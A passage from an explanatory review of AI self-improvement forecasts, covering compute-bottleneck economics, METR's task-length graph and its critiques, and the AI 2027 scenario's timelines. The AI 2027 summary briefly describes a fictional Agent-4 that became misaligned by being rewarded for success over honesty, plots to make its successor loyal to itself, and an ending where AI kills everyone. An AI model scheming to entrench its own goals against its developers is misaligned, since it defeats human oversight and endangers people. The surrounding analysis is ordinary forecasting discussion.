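| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for a software-only explosion. If compute and labour are substitutes, λ must be greater than β, as above. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, so the elasticity with respect to A must exceed 1 without any help from AI labour. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion alone.

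To find out which case applies, they collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their baseline version, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Their other version counts the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. This lowers the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

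The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, compute's share of spending rose while the share going to wages fell. One version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Since compute's share rose even as it got cheaper, buyers were using it in place of labor. The other version uses the price of one experiment at the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages, and the fact that buyers still spent a larger share on compute suggests they couldn't do without it. Which conclusion the spending supports depends on whether useful research requires experiments near the scale of the largest models.

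The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The baseline version has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct.

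AI might also reduce the need for large experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a large experiment from one a thousandth the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than humans at such predictions. If AI kept getting better at them, the bottleneck would ease.

There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms raised the efficiency of the first stage of training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help only on ever larger machines, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop progress. But developers expected to have more compute each year and so had little reason to search for methods that worked without it, which may also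 explain the pattern.

### How much progress research buys

The exponents λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When A grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort therefore gives λ/β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. If AI has fully automated research and compute isn't a bottleneck, a return above 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

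Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put the return above 1. They measured effort by the number of human researchers, but laboratories were also giving those researchers much more compute. If part of the progress came from that compute, the return to effort as a whole is lower than they estimated.

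An earlier survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) was less definite. According to Whitfill and Wu, it found that the return might be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. Both studies also estimate that software progress would not accelerate without the added feedback from AI labour, so neither contradicts the finding that ideas become harder to find.

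In 2023, Davidson built a larger model, in which AI improves chip design as well as software. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the model's forecast of how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, but the range was wide, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

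### A test with current figures

Full automation is a hypothetical case. To test the loop as it is now, Cunningham and colleagues split it into three factors and ask whether their product is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from AI capability × AI capability gained from efficiency

They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and the compute available for experiments. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more compute. They assume that one point also corresponds to 15% more algorithmic efficiency.

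The threshold follows from these two figures. Each point of progress uses up some of the easy ideas, and at a return of 1, research effort must rise by about 15% for each point to keep growth from slowing. The loop sustains itself if AI that is one point better supplies that 15% on its own. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

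The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, and it measures labour uplift rather than the total effect on research. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, although it appears to be getting stronger.

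This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of development rises tenfold a year. On that estimate, with research effort still tripling, the return would be 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below the 9% from the survey. The average may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

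### Naam's estimate and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives a more sceptical estimate. He calculates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but not to explode into superintelligence soon.

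Naam refers readers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own comparison of 15% with 9% gives a less than twofold gap. Two adjustments to their inputs bring the gap close to Naam's. The first is to count human labour as only part of research. If wages make up a third of spending, about their estimated share of the cost of training a model, making labour four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold. That is 2.9% per point, about a fifth of what the loop requires. The second is to assume that labour becomes only twice as productive, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. With both adjustments, the gain is about a tenth of what the loop requires.

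The other adjustment uses the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers. Figures from 2023 imply that an AI one point better is worth as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. If running AI takes a tenth of R&D spending, one point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is again five to ten times too little. But the one-tenth share is invented, and laboratories haven't published the real one.

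Smith summarises the observations behind Naam's estimate. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability speeds up research by less, and that faster progress requires exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas partly agree. They find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

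These observations aren't all independent evidence. The growing difficulty of progress is already included in the return to research, which is why the threshold is 15% rather than zero. Someone who accepts the calculation can't subtract diminishing returns again. The data on short research tasks are more useful because they bear on the most uncertain factor in the model.

The pace of progress also doesn't show which side of the threshold AI is on. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition from a model with a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder is greater than 1. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress below that threshold, and progress just above it can look ordinary.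 With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, an initial gain would take at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the laboratories did. This weakens both Naam's argument from the absence of acceleration and the opposite argument, that an acceleration would prove the loop self-sustaining.

The most important reply to Naam is that his estimate describes the present loop, while takeoff forecasts concern a future one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It must have started below 1%, and nobody outside the company knows how much further it will rise. Under the more favourable of the 2023 figures, the loop would reach the threshold if about half of all R&D spending went to running AI researchers. Under the less favourable one, it would fall just short even if all the spending did.

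In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that AI may be only a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI improves quickly wherever it can practise on problems with checkable answers, and Patel argues that AI research has such problems too. This is a good reason to expect research to respond more strongly to AI capability, but it doesn't address the compute bottleneck, since testing an idea for training large models may take far more compute than checking a proof.

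*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a reason why early successes might not continue. It compares an AI system to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If the robot can reach only 60% of the apples, it will never pick the other 40%, however long it runs. A better AI system reaches higher, so progress comes in jumps. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they made training roughly 11% faster. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real but didn't consider them groundbreaking. Running the agent for another two days probably wouldn't have produced another 11%. In this model, AI keeps accelerating without human help only if each generation makes a bigger improvement than the one before,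 which depends on how many easy improvements remain undiscovered.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become very good at improving algorithms, and at other work with easily checked results, without improving as quickly at messier tasks. AI self-improvement would then sustain itself, but the wider economy would change much less. Acceleration can also stop when AI improves only one of several components. For example, if a program wastes half of a chip's capacity, perfecting the program can at most double its speed. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that it won't lead to a fast takeoff.

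The calculation also leaves out loops that could make acceleration more likely. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Davidson and colleagues showed in 2026 how to combine such loops with the software loop, and the combination can pass the threshold even when the software loop alone doesn't. This acceleration would be slower because data centres take time to build, and it no longer holds hardware fixed. Laboratories also learn from each other. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories that each score 0.7 alone, and each gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, form a system that scores 1.1. The loop measured inside one company could therefore be too weak even though the industry as a whole has crossed the threshold.

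### How well each parameter is known

The table lists the quantities that determine whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration.

| Parameter | Current estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability gained from efficiency | About 4.5 ECI points per doubling | Assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect |
| Return to research | About 1, though published growth rates allow anything from below 1 to about 3 | Few data on training compute since 2024 or on total R&D spending |
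| Research effort gained per ECI point | Probably below 9% on average since February 2025 | Relies on staff judging their own productivity |
| Substitution between labour and compute | 2.58 or about zero | Covers four laboratories and assumes their research compute |
| Effect of AI capability on revenue and investment | No reliable estimate | Investors' expectations, not current revenue, pay for much of the spending |

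Research effort gained per point matters most, because it is poorly known and likely to change. Any estimate reflects the AI systems and working methods of its time, so one from early 2026 could be out of date within a year. How easily labour can substitute for compute then determines whether the gain can last as the AI workforce grows.

Much of the missing information already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how quickly their algorithms improve. The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also suggest surveying managers on how much more progress they think they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

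## METR's graph of task length and how far it can be extended

The economic models depend on quantities that AI companies mostly keep private. A simpler method is to measure what AI can do, draw a line through the results and extend it. The best-known example comes from METR, which plots the time horizon of each leading AI model against its release date. According to *Against the METR graph*, an article in the publication Transformer, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario called METR's graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

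### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which could be scored automatically. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

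METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a rating of two hours. Researchers estimated the ratings for 21 tasks without such timings.

Each AI model attempts every task several times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts per task, after which reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve to the results:

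chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. The values of h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

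Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. On this curve, it would complete 20% of ten-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 seconds or less. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord considers a different curve, in which the model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. That would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes and the 99% horizon at nearly two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

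In a January 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

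### Doubling times and the one-month task

Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues found it had doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, so over that period the graph didn't show the ever shorter doubling times of an intelligence explosion. But o3 lay above that curve, and Kwa and colleagues suspected growth had sped up in 2024.

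METR's revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), strengthened that suspicion. It expanded the suite to 228 tasks, raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or repaired tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed almost the same, at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models.

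The table shows 50% horizons from early 2026. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others from version 1.1.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
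| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper bound of the last interval is more than twelve times the lower bound. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate is. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

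Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees often start to become useful after about a month. Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours would have to grow 14-fold, or double 3.8 times, to reach that level. That would take 27 months at one doubling every seven months, or 15 months at one every four. The table repeats the calculation for o3 and GPT-6 Astra, taking a week as 40 hours and counting from METR's November update.

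| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 110 minutes, April 2025 | 6.5 | early 2029 | June 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | early 2028 | July 2027 |

The two rates gave dates about 20 months apart in April 2025 and now give dates about six months apart. The columns also provide a rough test of the rates, because the right one should give the same date from every starting point. The seven-month forecast has moved a year earlier since o3, while the four-month forecast has stayed within a few weeks of June 2027. Growth since early 2025 has therefore been close to the faster rate, although the measurements come from different versions of the suite.

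Uncertainty about a single model's task length can affect the forecast more than the doubling rate does. If task length doubles every seven months, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone gives forecast dates from November 2026 to the end of 2028.

Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on version 1.1, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could scale up this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the training used a large share. The reported 3.6 months suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026.

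Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink instead. They argue that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A commenter on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't yet lead a large project for a year.

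So far, cautious forecasts have been less accurate than extrapolating the trend. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative.

### Few long tasks and uncertain timings

The latest estimates depend most on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for using just 14 tasks to draw conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. METR still put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve toward a shorter horizon.

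Version 1.1 doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Timing people on even longer tasks would take many more hours of work. If three people each attempted 30 one-month tasks, they would work about 15,000 hours in total, six times as long as all the human attempts behind the original paper.

If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, its horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reanalysing the human data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 2.3-fold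 error would move the projected date when AI can complete one-month tasks by about five months at the faster doubling rate and eight at the slower one.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the ratings of the long tasks would be too low compared with those of the short tasks. The horizons of recent models would also be too low, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

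A more basic objection is that equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It finds that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the acceleration since 2024. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon kept growing quickly beyond the easy stretch, from 1 hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

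The 80% horizon is another reason for caution about the newest values. Todd puts it at about one hour for Opus 4.6, roughly a twelfth of the 50% horizon, although the two had previously risen together. He finds the model slightly above the trend at 50% reliability but on or slightly below it at 80%. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* took the gap as a sign that noise had inflated recent 50% values, and one reported that some METR staff agreed.

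METR responds to critics of the 50% standard that horizons at higher reliability should follow a similar trend. If so, demanding more reliability would delay a forecast but not overturn it. At the faster rate, the delay is nine months if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and 14 months if it is a twelfth. If the ratio between the two horizons keeps growing, the delay is not fixed.

### Clean tasks and real work

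METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier, as METR acknowledges. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the AI works. The models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both.

Kwa and colleagues also gave AI models real programming problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve these as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held more widely, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the project. Automatic scoring also overstates AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject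 roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark.

The sharpest criticism uses data from inside the AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the METR horizons implied by the same models' general benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's, while the implied horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

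Some of this gap may come from converting benchmark scores into horizons, because METR did not measure those values directly. Impossible tasks could also contribute, an objection Naam addresses in his essay. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks employees assign, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But METR directly measured a horizon of about an hour at 80% success for Opus 4.6, an older model, which is already five times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

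A constant gap would weaken the forecasts only a little, because at one doubling every four months, AI makes up a 33-fold difference in 20 months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the doubling time doesn't apply to real work. Kwa and colleagues found otherwise for messy tasks, but a computer could still score those tasks. Naam's evidence comes from real work but covers only a few months at one company.

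Real work may lag because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving at this kind of work as well. METR rated the best evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

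### Whether AI speeds up developers and discoveries

Another way to test the graph's relevance is to measure how much AI helps people with their own work. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The leading models at the time had horizons of about an hour. The slowdown is easier to understand given that maintainers are much faster than the contractors whose times METR used to measure task length.

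The 2025 trial no longer describes current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models do speed developers up, but the follow-up study could not reliably measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to do that work without it. The remaining tasks were ones where AI made less difference, so the raw results probably understate the benefit. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so each task may take longer from start to finish even though the developer completes more of them in a day. The 2025 trial's warning about self-reports still applies, and it matters because some of the highest estimates of labour uplift come from surveys of AI companies' own staff.

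Counting finished discoveries avoids relying on self-reports or artificial tasks. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithm design to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records are hard to interpret because the number of discoveries also rises when more people search or when companies spend more on computing. Results in all three fields are also relatively easy to check, so even a clear acceleration there might not extend to choosing a research direction or judging whether an experiment was worth running.

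### How long a horizon would automate research

Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to automate AI research, so even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not be enough to predict when that will happen. Todd thinks the horizons of Opus 4.6 should let researchers automate less than half of their work, which would make them less than twice as productive. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a horizon of about six months would double the speed of a company's research. The table extends the trend from 40 hours in November 2026 to three possible thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

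| Horizon needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | early 2028 | July 2027 |
| One year | early 2030 | October 2028 |
| Ten years | early 2032 | November 2029 |

The forecast date now depends more on the task length chosen as the threshold than on the growth rate. At the faster rate, raising the threshold from one month to ten years delays the date by more than two years. With a one-month threshold, switching to the slower rate delays it by only about six months. Kwa, who helped create the graph, published a simple model in February 2026 that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

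The trend is good evidence that AI will soon complete month-long software tasks about half the time, if the tasks are well specified and a computer can check the results. A critic who expects this to take a decade has to explain why the growth since 2019 should stop within the next two or three doublings. The trend is much weaker evidence about when AI will do research unaided, because that depends on judgement, reliability and a threshold that the graph doesn't measure. It also can't show whether AI progress is sustaining itself, because *METR Time Horizons* notes that the computing power behind the models historically grew about as fast as the horizons did.

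## The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

METR's graph shows the length of tasks AI can do, but not what would happen once AI could do them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes one possibility month by month. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and ends up with superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Scott Alexander (a well-known blogger), Eli Lifland (a competitive forecaster), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published the scenario through a group called the AI Futures Project, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

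### From automated coding to superintelligence

OpenBrain trains its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. The table shows how fast its algorithms improve at each stage, compared with the pace its researchers would manage without AI.

| Date in the story | AI system | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
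| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| August 2027 | AI systems that dominate the research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |

In AI 2027, automating coding speeds up AI research much less than it speeds up the coding itself. In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 amount to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast. Agent-3 lacks "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so the overall pace only about doubles. Progress accelerates sharply once AI also acquires research taste, and by September OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

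Meanwhile Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the White House decides it can't risk slowing down. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and it plans to make its successor loyal to it. In the first ending, the race continues and AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expects a few dozen technology executives and government officials to end up with most of the power even if things go well.

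### How likely the story was meant to be

None of the five had 2027 as their median date. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and the others' were later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

The story moves fast partly because of how the team wrote it. They kept asking what would happen next, and a writer who always picks the most likely next step leaves out the delays. Suppose a project has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking a year. A story that uses the most likely time for each step lasts 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go that well is only 17%, and the median project takes two years.

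Readers may not make this correction, because detail tends to make a story more believable while making it less probable. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the second event can't happen without the first. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that they hadn't thought of.

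*AI 2027* supplies many such reasons and backs them with graphs and technical appendices. The physicist who writes as titotal suspected that it spread because it combined a compelling story with apparently rigorous research. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged that the detail made the scenario less likely to come true than a vaguer one, and said the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

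But a wrong detail doesn't necessarily damage the forecast. In the story, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, and by August 2026 the team conceded that this apparently hadn't happened. The timing of automated research in America barely depends on that merger. A vivid story can also correct the opposite error of dismissing a possibility because it's hard to picture how it would happen. And the detail gave critics specific claims to check, which a vague warning about the coming decade would not have done.

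### A curve that barely notices where it starts

The team had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its graph, so the date didn't come from the graph. They published a timelines model to show why 2027 was plausible. It estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A separate takeoff model covered the rest of the scenario. It estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by AI's speed-up. For example, a step that would take people two years alone would take six months if AI made progress four times as fast.

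*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines only the timelines model. One version of it started from METR's 80% time horizon, then 15 minutes, and extended it to the length at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland put that threshold at ten years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones fit into a finite period:

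4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite by early 2029, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, counting 2,000 working hours a year and ignoring any help from AI.

| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Every doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
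| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that starts out 60 billion times less capable arrives only eight months later. When a Reddit user ran the team's own code with this lower starting point, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035, presumably because the runs with exponential growth took much longer.

Titotal found little support for this curve. One of the team's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but correcting for that would make recent progress look slower. The team also argued that each doubling gets easier as tasks get longer. Titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and long projects provide fewer of them.

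The model also fitted the past badly. It applied a further speed-up for AI's help with research, even to the "exponential" curve. Titotal ran this speed-up backwards and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3% to 30%. Titotal also drew two better-fitting curves that matched METR's 11 data points about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

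The team preferred a second version of the model, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The simulation then added time for the differences between a benchmark and a real job. titotal counted about 24 months of these additions, against 18 for the part based on time horizons, so more than half of the combined time came from direct guesses.

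### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. They withdrew the argument about release dates and agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent their model. They also promised to explain that the RE-Bench dates were based on judgement. By then Lifland had a revised model with median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, which still gave a 25% to 40% chance of them arriving by the end of 2027.

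The AI 2027 forecasters did not concede that a forecast should leave out whatever the data can't confirm. If automated research will speed up progress, a model that ignores it will predict progress that is too slow. Lifland called their model the "least bad" available and said that even without the faster curve, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would stay above 10%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data, while *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal that the curve was unjustified but defends using imperfect models.

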